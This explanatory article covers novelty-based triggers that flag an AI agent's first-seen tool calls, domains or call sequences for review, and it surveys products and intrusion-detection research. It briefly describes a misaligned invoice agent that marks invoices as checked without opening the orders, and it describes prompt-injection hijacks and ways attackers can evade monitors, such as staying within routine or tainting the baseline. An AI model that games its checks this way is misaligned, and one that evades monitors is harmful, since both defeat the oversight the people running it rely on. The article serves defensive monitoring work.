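# Novelty in an AI agent's action history as a trigger for closer review

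## What a novelty trigger is and why one might work

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as a mail client, a database or a payment service, often without a person approving each step. Each action is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, the arguments the agent passes to it, and the response. The software that runs the agent can log these calls and their targets, and this log is the agent's action history. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting abnormal agent behavior, defines the history as a sequence (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where each a is an action and each o is what the environment returned.

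A novelty trigger is a rule that sends an action to closer review when it is new to the agent, without judging whether it is harmful. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's control still has to act through its tools, which makes the action history a sensible place to apply such a rule. In a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, reported in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), 43% of respondents named AI agents as their main planned investment in behavioral monitoring. Nearly half said their organizations were not at all effective at working out what normal agent behavior looks like, though about two in five said they were very or extremely effective.

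### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company runs an agent that processes supplier invoices. Every morning the agent reads a shared mailbox, looks up each sender in a supplier database, checks the invoice against the order on file and emails a confirmation. After three months it has made about 6,000 tool calls, using four tools and writing to 140 supplier domains. Then it addresses an email with an attached file to a domain that appears nowhere in its history.

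To notice this, a monitoring program needs a baseline, which is a summary of the agent's action history that shows what is normal for that agent. Here a list of the four tools and a list of the 140 domains would be enough. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation for a piece of agent software, describes almost the same method. The software keeps a set of known tools, domains and file paths for each agent. It only records for the first 24 hours, and after that it raises an alert whenever the agent contacts a domain or uses a tool for the first time.

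Each agent has its own baseline because agents differ so much. A security vendor's executive notes in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that a 3 a.m. login may look odd for a person, but an agent may work around the clock. The same article gives the example of a finance agent, which would normally open the accounting system but not the HR software. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, so monitoring might count the emails a customer-support agent sends and the commands a coding agent runs.

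### The exact rule

To build a novelty trigger, an engineer chooses a feature of the tool call and a window of past actions to compare it with. The trigger fires on a first-seen event, when the feature's value for the new action differs from its value for every action in the window. Graded versions give each action a novelty score that measures how much it differs from those past actions.

Elastic's *New terms rules*, the documentation for a security-monitoring product, describes a working novelty trigger. An analyst picks one to three fields and a history window, and the product raises an alert when a value appears that was not seen in that window. One sample rule flags a program that runs for the first time in 30 days. Another flags a user who logs in to a machine for the first time in 14 days, even if the user and the machine are each familiar.

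Whether a novelty trigger fires depends on which feature of the agent's actions it tracks. Our invoice agent sends mail every day, so a trigger that tracks only tool names would not fire on that Tuesday, but one that tracks domains would. A sequence of calls can also be new even when each call is familiar. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) illustrates data theft with two everyday calls, one that reads a file and one that sends an email. An agent might have made both calls hundreds of times but never one straight after the other. Intrusion-detection researchers call the first appearance of a single item a "foreign symbol" and the first appearance of a sequence a "foreign n-gram", terms that *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) takes from earlier work.

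The window's length also affects what counts as new. If the invoice agent sends a file to the auditors once a year, that action will count as new every year under a 30-day window.

Microsoft already offers something close to a novelty trigger for agents registered with Entra, its identity management service. It builds a baseline of each agent's activity and flags "unfamiliar resource access" when the agent targets resources it does not usually access. An administrator can then investigate and either confirm that the agent is compromised or mark it as safe. The logic is the same as in a strict first-seen rule, but looser, because a resource the agent has rarely used could also count as unfamiliar.

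### What a novelty trigger is not

An allowlist names the tools and destinations that an agent may use. The invoice agent sometimes has to email new suppliers, so its allowlist permits mail to any address, and the file goes out. An agent may have permission to do hundreds of things that it has never done. Monitoring of people also uses this difference between what is permitted and what is usual. Pogorelec explains that a sign-in outside someone's usual pattern can draw attention even when the password is right.

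A signature describes something defenders already know to be bad, such as the address of a server that criminals have used before. Gates and Taylor call this approach reactive, since an attack must exist before anyone can write its signature. A domain that an attacker registered yesterday will match no signature, but a novelty trigger would catch it because the agent has never contacted it.

A harm monitor, often a second AI model, judges the action itself. It has to work out whether an attached file is confidential and whether the recipient should receive it. A first-seen rule only looks up a value in a list, which takes so little compute that the rule can run on every call. Real products can combine the two. NabaOS rates a first access to a temporary file as low severity and a first access to a private login key as high. Both accesses are new, so the difference in severity comes from a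 judgment about which files are sensitive.

People most easily confuse a novelty trigger with a check of whether an action fits the current task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) presents a check of this second kind. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a plan of permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. In one example, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the calendar entry contains a planted instruction to email an attacker. The agent obeys, but the audit blocks the email because the plan lists only calendar and contact lookups. A novelty trigger based on tool names might well have missed the email, since many office assistants send email every day.

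The reverse can also happen. If a stranger takes over a user's account and gives the agent a new task, the agent's calls will fit that task, and Shavit notes that the task test then can't identify who is asking. Comparing the calls with the account's history could at least show that they are unusual. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, also resembles the task test. It shows a language model the user's request and the actions so far, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Neither check needs a record of what the agent did before the current task.

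### New and harmless, familiar and harmful

The file may be a routine payment notice to a supplier the company signed on Monday, in which case the action is new but harmless. Or one of the morning's invoices may have contained hidden instructions to export the supplier list, including bank details, and mail it to an outside address. The domain is new in both cases, so the trigger fires in both and can't be expected to distinguish them.

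Suppose a fraudster breaks into a real supplier's mailbox and writes to say that the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent updates the record, as it does several times a month, and the next payment goes to the fraudster. The trigger doesn't fire because every tool and domain involved is familiar. The engineer could also track bank account numbers, which would catch this fraud but raise an alert every time an honest supplier changes banks.

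### The argument in four premises

The idea that intruders can be detected by their unusual behavior goes back to a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Gates and Taylor later identified nine assumptions that researchers had added to it, including that attacks look abnormal, that attack-free data is available to learn from, and that administrators can interpret the anomalies they receive. The case for a novelty trigger on an AI agent depends on four premises.

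1. Harmful actions tend to be new to the agent. This is false if the harm runs through familiar tools and destinations, as in the bank-account fraud. It is also false if an attacker learns the agent's routine and stays inside it, or if the agent has done so many different things that hardly anything is new to it any more.

2. Harmless actions are new seldom enough for reviewers to look at them. An agent that does research on the web may reach dozens of new sites before lunch, and for such an agent the premise fails. It can fail for a repetitive agent too, if the engineer picks too fine a feature, such as the full name of every file. The premise is weaker than one that Gates and Taylor attack, namely that anomalous activity is malicious. Nearly every alert can be false, provided there are few enough of them.

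3. The history is clean and stays representative. If an attacker was already steering the agent when the recording began, the baseline contains the attack. NabaOS lists attacks during the learning period as the thing its detector misses. The premise also fails when the work changes, through a new model, new tools or new customers, and the baseline goes on describing the old job. Updating the baseline helps, but it carries its own risk. In NabaOS, using a new tool or path adds it to the known set, so a harmful action that slips past review once will raise no alert the next time.

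4. Review can tell harmful from harmless. A reviewer who sees only a domain and a file name can do little better than guess. To judge an agent's action, as Pogorelec describes, a security team may need to know what the assignment was, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted in. The premise fails if that information is missing, or if reviewers have no time to read it. It can also fail because people disagree about what counts as harmful, which varies from one organization to another.

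The trigger depends on every premise, so moderate weaknesses compound. If it flags 80% of harmful actions and reviewers recognize 70% of those, the company catches 56% of harmful actions.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If an agent takes 1,010 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the trigger flags 8 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%. The first premise concerns recall, and the second concerns the false-positive rate and the number of actions it applies to.

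A third number, precision, is the share of alerts that are real, and reviewers experience it directly. Here it is 8 out of 58, or about 14%. Precision drops as harmful actions get rarer, even if the detector does not change.

Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it covers every alarm threshold in one number. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The trigger above has only two scores, "new" and "not new", and its AUROC is 0.875, because the harmful action scores higher in 76% of pairs and the two tie in another 23%.

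Of the detector's 58 alerts, 50 are false, even though it sounds like a good detector. Those numbers are made up, but real detectors can have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that one of their detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacked.

The percentages also depend on whether they are calculated per tool call or per session. If false alarms are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per call means that about 40% of harmless 50-call sessions raise at least one alert.

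### Hijacked and misaligned agents

A hijacked agent is one that an outsider steers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent may read. The invoice with hidden text is an example. Without any outsider involved, a misaligned agent pursues something its operators do not want. For example, the invoice agent might have learned in training that finishing quickly earns a reward, so it marks invoices as checked without opening the order.

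There is decent reason to expect a hijacked agent's actions to differ from its earlier ones. A hijack begins when the agent reads the attacker's text, and until then the history shows the agent doing its job. Afterwards the agent serves someone who had no part in that job and who usually wants data sent to an address or money sent to an account. Those destinations are likely to be new to the history.

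An agent may have been misaligned from the start. If the same model has made every call in the history, an agent that skips checks today probably skipped them in its first week, so the baseline includes the shortcut as normal behavior. The agent can also do all of its damage with the tools it routinely uses, without contacting an outside recipient.

This tendency has exceptions on both sides. A hijacker could have the agent approve an inflated invoice from a regular supplier, which would look routine. A misaligned agent could behave well for months and then do something entirely new once it gets a new tool or wider access. If it tried to copy company data to an outside server, for instance, it would need a destination it had never used, and a novelty trigger would be as likely to catch it as to catch a hijack.

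## How an action history becomes a baseline and a novelty score

Before a novelty trigger can run, an engineer has to decide whose past actions make up the history, which actions count as the same, and how to turn a difference into a number. These choices determine whether the trigger fires when an agent sends company data to an outside server. They also determine how many harmless actions will look new, which the engineer can estimate from the history before any alert reaches a reviewer.

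### Whose history it is

The invoice agent is an easy case because one agent does one job under one name. Other companies start a fresh copy of an agent for every task and shut it down a minute later, or let 500 employees share one assistant that works with the permissions of whichever employee is using it. "New to the agent" could then mean new to that copy, new to the assistant as a whole, or new to the employee who gave it the task.

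The narrowest history covers a single session. grith's *Behavioural anomaly* (2026), the documentation for a program that screens an agent's calls, describes a filter that starts from nothing in each session. It averages activity over the past five minutes, because agents change what they do as a session goes on. The developers admit that the filter misfires when an agent switches, for example, from reading code to running tests, and for such agents they advise a separate session for each task. But the filter contributes nothing until a session reaches 200 calls, and a session that covers one task may never get there. The invoice agent, which makes fewer than 100 calls a morning, wouldn't reach 200.

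Shavit also found runs too short to profile. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing attacks on agents, a run lasts only three to five calls, so Shavit strung 20 to 30 tasks together into artificial sessions of about 51 calls. A detector that learned from each session alone and started scoring at the 20th call could score 61% of the calls. In sessions of about 20 calls, it could score only 10% and did little better than guessing.

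A history tied to the agent's registered identity lasts longer than any one session, and Microsoft builds its Entra baselines this way. But when several people share an assistant, its history combines the actions it took for all of them. If the sales team has it open the customer database every day, opening that database won't look new when an attacker hijacks the assistant while it works for someone in the warehouse. Separate histories for each user would solve this, but with 500 users, each would hold on average a five-hundredth of the data. At the other extreme, an engineer could pool everything that one AI model does in every company that uses it, but then hardly any action would be new.

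Some systems keep several histories. ai-era's *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a summary of a March 2026 talk about Salesforce's agents, describes baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organization. It calls an action that is abnormal on all three "statistically near-impossible by chance". The three baselines aren't independent, so that conclusion doesn't follow. When a customer connects a new database, for example, the first query to it is new to the user, the agent and the organization.

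An engineer can also keep a history for the target of an action. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's computer systems, with baselines for people, devices, services, jobs and containers. Most of the baselines record what each of these does, but one records who reads each dataset and flags a new reader. If three accounts normally open the payroll file, an agent that opens it stands out even on its first day, when it has no history of its own.

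### Agents with no past

Most software spends a set period learning a new agent's baseline before its alerts count. This period is 12 hours for Canale, 24 hours for NabaOS and about 14 days for Salesforce. ai-era notes that no published study has worked out the best length. NabaOS's developers chose a full day because most agents follow a daily rhythm, such as email at 7 a.m. and a summary at 6 p.m. A one-day baseline would usually miss a monthly task, such as running payroll on the last Friday of the month.

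NabaOS's learning period is based on elapsed time, which is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. An agent that makes five calls on its first day leaves the learning period with a baseline of five calls, so nearly everything it does on the second day will be new. grith avoids this by counting calls instead, but a short-lived agent then never reaches the threshold. A third program, described in Aegis's *Anomaly Detection*, treats every action as normal until the agent has a profile.

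A company can use the combined history of a peer group, meaning other agents in the same role, instead of waiting for a new agent to build up its own. If the company with the invoice agent starts a second one for a subsidiary, the new agent's baseline can begin with the first agent's 140 supplier domains.

Security researchers worked this out first for human users. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (Perusquía, Griffin and Villa, 2020) reviews a model that predicts how often each user will log in to each machine. The model gives every user and every machine a score on each of the same hidden features, which might correspond to a department or a job title. It multiplies the user's score by the machine's score for each feature, then adds up the results to get the expected number of log-ins. If a newcomer's first few log-ins resemble those of the accountants,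 the model will predict log-ins to the ledger and almost none to the personnel system, even though the newcomer has never used either.

For human accounts, Microsoft's security-monitoring product Sentinel can report separately that a user has opened a resource for the first time in 180 days, that the user's peers rarely open it, and that nobody in the organization has opened it before. The window varies by feature, from 30 days for a browser to 90 for a country and 180 for an action. Separate comparisons let an analyst see whether something is new to one person or to everybody, which a single pooled history would hide. Pooling can also hide what is new to an individual agent. If one agent out of twenty deals with a foreign tax office, a pooled baseline treats that office as familiar for the other nineteen.

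*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for companies to record and exchange agent baselines. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's standards body. Sharif submitted it as an individual, and it has no standing as a standard. Each agent has one baseline for the past 24 hours and another for the past 90 days, and the monitoring software must compare new behavior with both, mainly to expose slow drift. A recognized authority signs the list of agents in each peer group, because a compromised agent could otherwise claim to belong to a group with a wider range of normal behavior. An agent's baselines can also move with it to another company's servers, so that it is not treated as a new agent there.

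### What counts as the same action

Every tool call is new if every detail counts, since no two calls have the same timestamp. The engineer therefore has to discard some detail, and how much to discard is probably the most important decision in building the baseline and novelty score.

The tool name is the coarsest choice. The invoice agent will use all four of its tools on the first morning, and after that the trigger will not fire until someone installs a fifth. Tool plus domain is finer. Full arguments are too fine to be useful, because each confirmation email quotes a different invoice number and therefore counts as new.

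The choice also depends on what the company can record. *TraceAegis* uses only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, which a network gateway can log. It leaves out the agent's prompts and reasoning because the company running the monitor often can't access them.

The way a system stores file paths affects what counts as new. NabaOS protects privacy by storing each path as a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint. Two fingerprints match only if the paths are identical, so a report that the agent saves under today's date is a new path every day. grith counts path prefixes instead, so all the files in one folder can count as the same place. NabaOS also stops adding paths once an agent's set holds 10,000, until older ones expire. An agent that writes 100 new files a day would fill the set in 100 days, and any path not already in it would then presumably count as new every time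 the agent used it.

A baseline can also record the order of calls. Four tools allow 64 different sequences of three calls, and the invoice agent could easily go through the common ones in its first week. Forty tools allow 64,000, far too many for 6,000 calls to cover, so most unseen sequences are harmless combinations that haven't come up yet. To avoid flagging too many of these, one of Canale's detectors evaluates an event only if the pair of events before it has already occurred 20 times. It then flags the event if it isn't among the ten most likely to follow that pair. Unlike a first-seen rule, it tolerates an unfamiliar pair but can flag a familiar event that ranks eleventh. It ignores the time between events, so it treats an email sent one second after a file read the same as one sent an hour later.

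Exact matching also fails when different strings have the same meaning, such as "Please find the payment confirmation attached" and "Attached is your confirmation of payment". Text embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The engineer can write each tool call as a line of text, embed it, and measure its distance from the embeddings of earlier calls.

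*A Two-Level Clinical Novelty Prioritization Framework for Disease Trajectories* (2026), which ranks patterns in health records by how new they are to the medical literature, gives a formula that would work for tool calls too:

d(q) = (1/20) × Σ [1 − cos(q, j)], summed over the 20 nearest reference texts j

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so a text that closely resembles others has a distance near 0. The raw distance means little by itself, so the framework converts it to a percentile by comparing it with the distances of 1,000 reference texts. A text at the 95th percentile has a greater distance than 95% of those references. The share of new texts that score that high may differ from 5%, so an engineer who sets the threshold there can't count on a 5% alert rate.

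Embeddings blur details that matter in some frauds. A payment to an account ending in 4471 gets almost the same embedding as a payment to one ending in 4417, because the two texts mean almost the same thing. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system in which AI models investigate intrusions, uses both exact string matching and embedding similarity. It compares a suspicious item with its most similar known counterpart and with harmless peers of the same type. It instructs the model doing the comparison to flag a mismatch only if the behavior that differs looks wrong in itself.

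### Turning a difference into a number

The simplest score is a yes or no for whether a pair, such as a tool and a domain, is already in the history. Canale's baselines use this score in most of their 16 categories, including pairs of person and device, job and outside address, and service and the service it calls.

A yes-or-no score is the same for a domain the agent contacted once, eleven weeks ago, as for one it contacts every hour. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, can distinguish the two. The logarithm is usually to base 2, so an event with a probability of one half scores 1 bit and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. In Sharif's worked example, a shopping agent makes 95% of its payments through one system, until a planted instruction makes it use another. A payment through the usual system scores 0.07 bits. If the agent had used the other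 system for the remaining 5%, a payment through it would score 4.3 bits.

The trouble comes with events that have never happened. An engineer who estimates probability as a simple share of past events gives them a probability of zero, and the surprisal of zero is infinite. Every new domain would then get the same infinite score. The remedy is to set aside some probability for the unseen. Perusquía and colleagues describe a standard way to do this, the Dirichlet process, which gives the probability that the next item is x as

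P(x) = (nₓ + θ × P₀(x)) / (n + θ)

Here nₓ is the number of times x has occurred, and n is the number of observations so far. P₀(x) is a guess, made before looking at any data, about how likely x is, and θ sets the weight given to that guess.

For example, suppose a research agent has made 2,000 web requests, θ is 24, and the guess P₀ is spread evenly over a million possible domains. A domain the agent has visited 400 times scores 2.3 bits, one it has visited once scores about 11, and a particular domain it has never visited scores about 26. The last score depends heavily on the assumed number of domains, which is more or less invented. An engineer could instead give well-known websites a larger share of P₀, so that a first visit to an encyclopedia scores lower than a first visit to an obscure domain.

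Perusquía and colleagues also describe a score that depends less on that guess. For each new connection between computers, they add up the probabilities of every destination no more likely than the one observed. The sum is a p-value, and a small p-value means a surprising connection. If 24 of the research agent's domains appear once, a new domain gets a p-value of about 1.2% and a domain seen once gets about 2.4%, however many unseen domains the engineer assumes. The method then combines the p-values for each computer's connections and ranks the computers, so an analyst can review the most surprising ones first.

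Volume needs a different measure because it is a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question. NabaOS divides the current hour's tool calls by the hourly average and raises an alert when the ratio exceeds 3. An agent that averages 5 calls an hour and now makes 18 has a ratio of 3.6. Agents that make few calls trigger the alert easily, since one that averages a call every two hours reaches a ratio of 4 with just two calls in an hour. Canale uses z-scores, which divide the distance from the mean by the standard deviation. If the mean is 5, a count of 18 scores a clearly unusual 6.5 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 1.3 when it is 10, which is normal for a busy hour.

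Shavit applies the same idea to many measurements at once. The detector takes the last 20 calls and computes how often each tool appears, how varied the arguments are and how the calls are spaced in time. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average, a version of the z-score for many measurements that accounts for which ones usually rise and fall together. Both this score and a z-score can flag unusual behavior even when nothing happens for the first time. For example, they can detect an agent that sends a regular supplier fifty files instead of one, which a set of known domains would miss.

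Sharif's draft combines the rate of events, the mix of event types, the likelihood of the chosen tool and the agreement with peers into one score between 0 and 1. It leaves the weights to developers, so two products that follow it could score the same action quite differently. In the worked example, the payment's recipient is new to the agent, which adds to the score. But the draft's minimal baseline record has no list of recipients. It has only an index of how concentrated the payments are, which can't show whether a particular recipient is new. A developer who wants to check for new recipients has to add the list, which the draft permits.

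### How often harmless actions will be new

The argument's second premise is that new harmless actions are rare enough for people to review. An engineer can check this in advance with a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised and Good published in 1953.

Take an agent's last n requests and ask whether the final one was new when it arrived. It was new if its domain appears nowhere else among the n, which is to say if the domain appears exactly once. Now suppose that the order of the requests carries no information, so that any of the n could equally well have come last. The chance that the last request was new is then the number of domains seen once, N₁, divided by n. The next request should behave much like the last one, so

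chance that the next request is new ≈ N₁ / n

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates the estimate with 15 answers that a language model gave to one question. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The true figure in this constructed example was 21%.

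Suppose the research agent makes 500 web requests a day. After four days it has made 2,000, and 24 domains appear exactly once. The chance that the next request goes to a new domain is 24/2,000, or 1.2%, which is about 6 new domains a day. If the engineer counts domain and path together, treating each page as a separate destination, 700 pages might appear exactly once. The chance is then 35%, or about 175 first-seen events a day. The agent's behavior is the same in both cases, but at three minutes per event, a reviewer would need 18 minutes a day to check 6 events and almost nine hours to check 175.

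Both figures are slightly too high, because a new domain that the agent visits twice in a day is only new the first time. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, which Vipulanandan and colleagues also use, corrects for this. Let t be the number of coming requests divided by the number already in the history, and let N₂ and N₃ be the numbers of domains seen twice and three times. The expected number of new domains is then

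t × N₁ − t² × N₂ + t³ × N₃ − …

Here t is 500/2,000, or 0.25. If 16 domains appear twice, the correction is 1, so the engineer should expect about 5 new domains tomorrow instead of 6.

A longer history lowers the rate because rare domains have more time to appear. A domain that the agent visits once in 2,000 requests on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a history of 2,000 requests and a 2% chance of being absent from one of 8,000. The decline can be slow, though, because there are always rarer domains that haven't appeared yet. If domain frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of one half, which is plausible for web browsing, the history has to become four times as long for the rate to halve. The 6 new domains a day would become 3 after 16 days and 1.5 after 64. With a 30-day window, the rate stops falling after 30 days.

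Finer categories raise the rate of first-seen events because splitting a category can add such events but never remove any. For example, a request to a new domain is always a new combination of domain and path, but a request to a known domain is also a new combination if the agent hasn't used that path there before.

The formula assumes that each fetch is independent of the earlier ones, but a research agent that finds a useful site will often fetch several pages from it in a row. If the agent fetched at least two pages from every site it visited, no domain would appear only once, and the estimate would be zero even if the agent found new sites every day. Counting each domain once per task, however many pages the agent fetches there, removes most of this error. The formula also assumes that the agent's job stays the same.

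The estimate is also fragile when the history is short. Vipulanandan and colleagues warn that in small samples, a few more or fewer items seen once can change it a lot. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound for n independent observations. The probability that the true chance of a new item exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For a margin of 5 percentage points, the bound is 0.7% after 2,000 observations. After 200, the number of calls grith waits for, it is 61%, which is too loose to be useful. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) explains that the estimate's percentage error need not shrink to zero even with unlimited data, though it does when the frequencies of rare items fall off roughly as a power law.

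The estimate is still useful. An engineer mostly needs to know whether to expect 6 alerts a day or 175, and can find out by applying the formula to a few days of logs. However, the estimate covers only harmless actions, and counts of past harmless requests can't be used to work out how many harmful actions are also new.

If a rule fires too often, the software can discount it instead of dropping it. In the system Canale recommends, a signal with score s from a rule that fires f times a day gets the weight s / (1 + f/10). A new domain with a score of 0.8 and 6 firings a day would weigh 0.5, while a new page with the same score and 175 firings would weigh 0.04. The system combines weights as if each were an independent chance of trouble, and it considers an alert once the total reaches 0.7. Two new domains in quick succession are enough, because they total 0.75. It would take 28 new pages to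 reach 0.7, and they would also need support from another kind of signal. The danger is that a harmful page among the 175 gets the same small weight as the rest.

### First-seen rules in current agent software

Several products for monitoring agents already contain rules of this sort, and they differ mainly in what they do once something is new.

| Software | What counts as new | When the rule starts | What follows |
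|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | A tool, a domain or an exact file path | 24 hours after the agent's creation | Low severity for a tool, medium for a domain, low to high for a path |
| grith | A host unlike those the session has contacted, or an unusual class of operation | After 200 calls in the session | 1 to 1.5 points per anomaly, 3 at most |
| Aegis | An action type or a target | Once the agent has a profile | A severity from 0 to 1 and a suggested policy action |

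Elastic has published general first-seen rules that work on any security log, and one specifically for AI tools, *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*. This rule looks for an AI program on a Mac that connects to a domain it doesn't usually contact, which could mean that a planted instruction or a malicious plug-in has redirected it. The rule has medium severity and runs every five minutes, so an alert can arrive several minutes after the program has sent data.

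These settings are design choices. NabaOS, grith and Aegis publish no figures on how many attacks their rules catch or how many false alarms they raise, so their documentation doesn't show whether 200 calls is a better threshold than 50. The makers disagree about how much novelty should count. grith's developers call anomaly detection without known examples of attacks "the most false-positive-prone form of defense". They keep its points low, so it can get a call held up or refused only when something else about the call is already suspicious, such as access to a sensitive file. NabaOS can block a request because of a single new path, if the path leads to stored passwords or keys.

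NabaOS's severity levels also nearly reverse the ranking that surprisal would give. Agents use few tools and many domains, so a new tool is usually the rarer event and would score higher. NabaOS rates it low and only logs it, though someone might notice it on a dashboard. Its developers seem to have ranked events by potential harm, and a new domain is where stolen data would go. Under these settings, the invoice agent's email to an unknown address would be a medium alert. NabaOS would notify the security channel, but the email would still go out.

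## What monitoring of computer users and services has shown

Security researchers have compared current behavior with records of past behavior for almost forty years. They began with people and later did the same for programs, links between machines and whole companies. Unlike the makers of the agent monitors described above, many of them counted both the attacks they caught and the false alarms they raised. Rules that flagged anything seen for the first time often caught a fair share of intrusions, but in large organizations most of the alerts were usually for harmless new behavior.

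### From user profiles to the habits of programs

Denning's 1987 model describes activity on a computer as subjects acting on objects. A subject is usually a user or a program running on a user's behalf, and an object might be a file, a program or a printer. The computer records each action along with its subject, its object, any error, the resources used and the time. Monitoring software uses these records to build profiles of normal behavior, such as how often a user logs in from a particular terminal or how much processor time a program takes. When a new record falls too far outside its profile, the software reports an anomaly. The model fits an AI agent with hardly any change, since the agent can be treated as the subject, the tool call as the action, and the domain or database as the object.

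Denning recognized that an anomaly could have an innocent cause. A user might have changed tasks, learned a new skill or mistyped a command, or a software update might have changed behavior. New users set off too many alarms because they have no profile, but ignoring those alarms would let an intruder use a new account freely. Denning suggested starting with wide tolerances that narrow as data comes in, and comparing new users with groups of other users, much as Microsoft's Sentinel does today.

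Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, avoided some of the harmless changes in people's behavior by monitoring programs instead. They chose programs with special privileges, such as mail servers, because each does one narrow job in much the same way from month to month.

A running program uses system calls to request operations from the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. Suppose a program makes seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap (mmap maps a file into memory). Sliding a three-call window along this list one call at a time gives four distinct sequences, which form the baseline. If the sixth call is later mmap instead of read, two of the five windows contain sequences that are not in the baseline. Each differs from its closest baseline sequence in one position. The novelty score is this number of differing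 positions, known as the Hamming distance.

Hofmeyr and colleagues built their baselines from sequences of ten system calls. For the mail server sendmail, they sent 112 varied test messages and recorded more than 1.5 million calls. These contained only 1,318 distinct sequences, out of roughly 10¹⁷ that sendmail's 53 different calls could have formed. The researchers then staged five successful break-ins against sendmail, a print program and a file server, and all five produced sequences absent from the baselines. In most of the break-ins, the most unusual sequence differed from every known one in at least five of its ten positions. The attack that left the weakest trace produced as few as seven new sequences, each differing from a known one in at most two positions.

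Those tests could not produce false alarms, because the baseline contained everything the test messages had caused. To measure false alarms, the researchers recorded the print program on 77 machines at MIT for two weeks and set the threshold so that the detector just caught the one known attack. With a baseline from 700 print jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day across all the machines. Doubling the baseline halved the rate. Some of the alarms came from real faults, such as a full disk. For a program with a narrow job, new harmless behavior was rare enough to review, though one attack is little evidence of how many others the detector would catch.

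Baselines also differed between sites. MIT and the University of New Mexico ran the same print program on the same operating system, but in one comparison their baselines shared only 141 sequences, which made up 40% of New Mexico's and 29% of MIT's. A company that buys an agent therefore probably can't rely on a ready-made baseline.

The method uses only the order of calls, not their arguments, so an invoice agent that mails a file to a thief might make the same sequence of calls as one that mails it to a supplier. Hofmeyr and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password and uses the programs as intended. Catching that intruder requires a record of who connects to what.

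### The first link between two machines

An intruder with a stolen password usually gets into one machine and wants something on another. The intruder may not know which machines the first one normally contacts, so searching for data or more passwords tends to create new connections. Monitoring software can detect these using only a list of which pairs of machines have connected before.

Much of the research on this idea uses logs that the Los Alamos National Laboratory published from its own network. The logs cover 58 days and about 1.05 billion log-in events, and label the actions of a red team, a group of testers who attack a network with its owner's permission. In *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2019) modeled the network as about 18,000 computers with 400,000 links. One of the four computers that the red team used had 534 outgoing links, and 296 of them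 were part of the attack.

Some new links are more informative than others. A server that everybody uses receives new visitors all the time, while a laptop in the payroll office may receive none for months. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues used the first day, before the red team was active, to estimate how often each computer receives new links. If a given machine makes first contact with the target at a rate of λ per day, the chance that it does so within t days is roughly

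1 − e^(−λt)

For a link that appears after ten days, this gives 63% if λ is 0.1 and 1% if λ is 0.001, where a lower percentage means a more surprising link.

The machine at the other end of the link matters too. Perusquía and colleagues describe a model by Metelli and Heard in which the expected rate of a new link is

base rate × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the two machines, and each β, learned from data, measures how much that fact matters. The facts include how many machines the first one has already reached, how many have reached the second, and whether the first machine's last link, or its last two, were also new. If the β for "last link was new" were 0.7, a machine that had just made a new link would be about twice as likely to make another, so the next one would be less surprising. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent's first new domain in a month deserves more attention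 than a research agent's twentieth that morning. However, an intruder who contacts ten new machines in a row may start to look like a machine that routinely makes new links.

Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues combined the evidence from all of a computer's new links into one score and ranked the 18,000 computers. Their best method ranked one of the four red-team computers second, but the others came 384th, 550th and 1,079th, so a security team that checked the top ten would have found only one. Small statistical choices also affected the rankings greatly. With ordinary p-values, the computer that had ranked second tied for 8,118th, because every machine a computer never contacted contributes a p-value of 1, and thousands of these outweighed the few small values.

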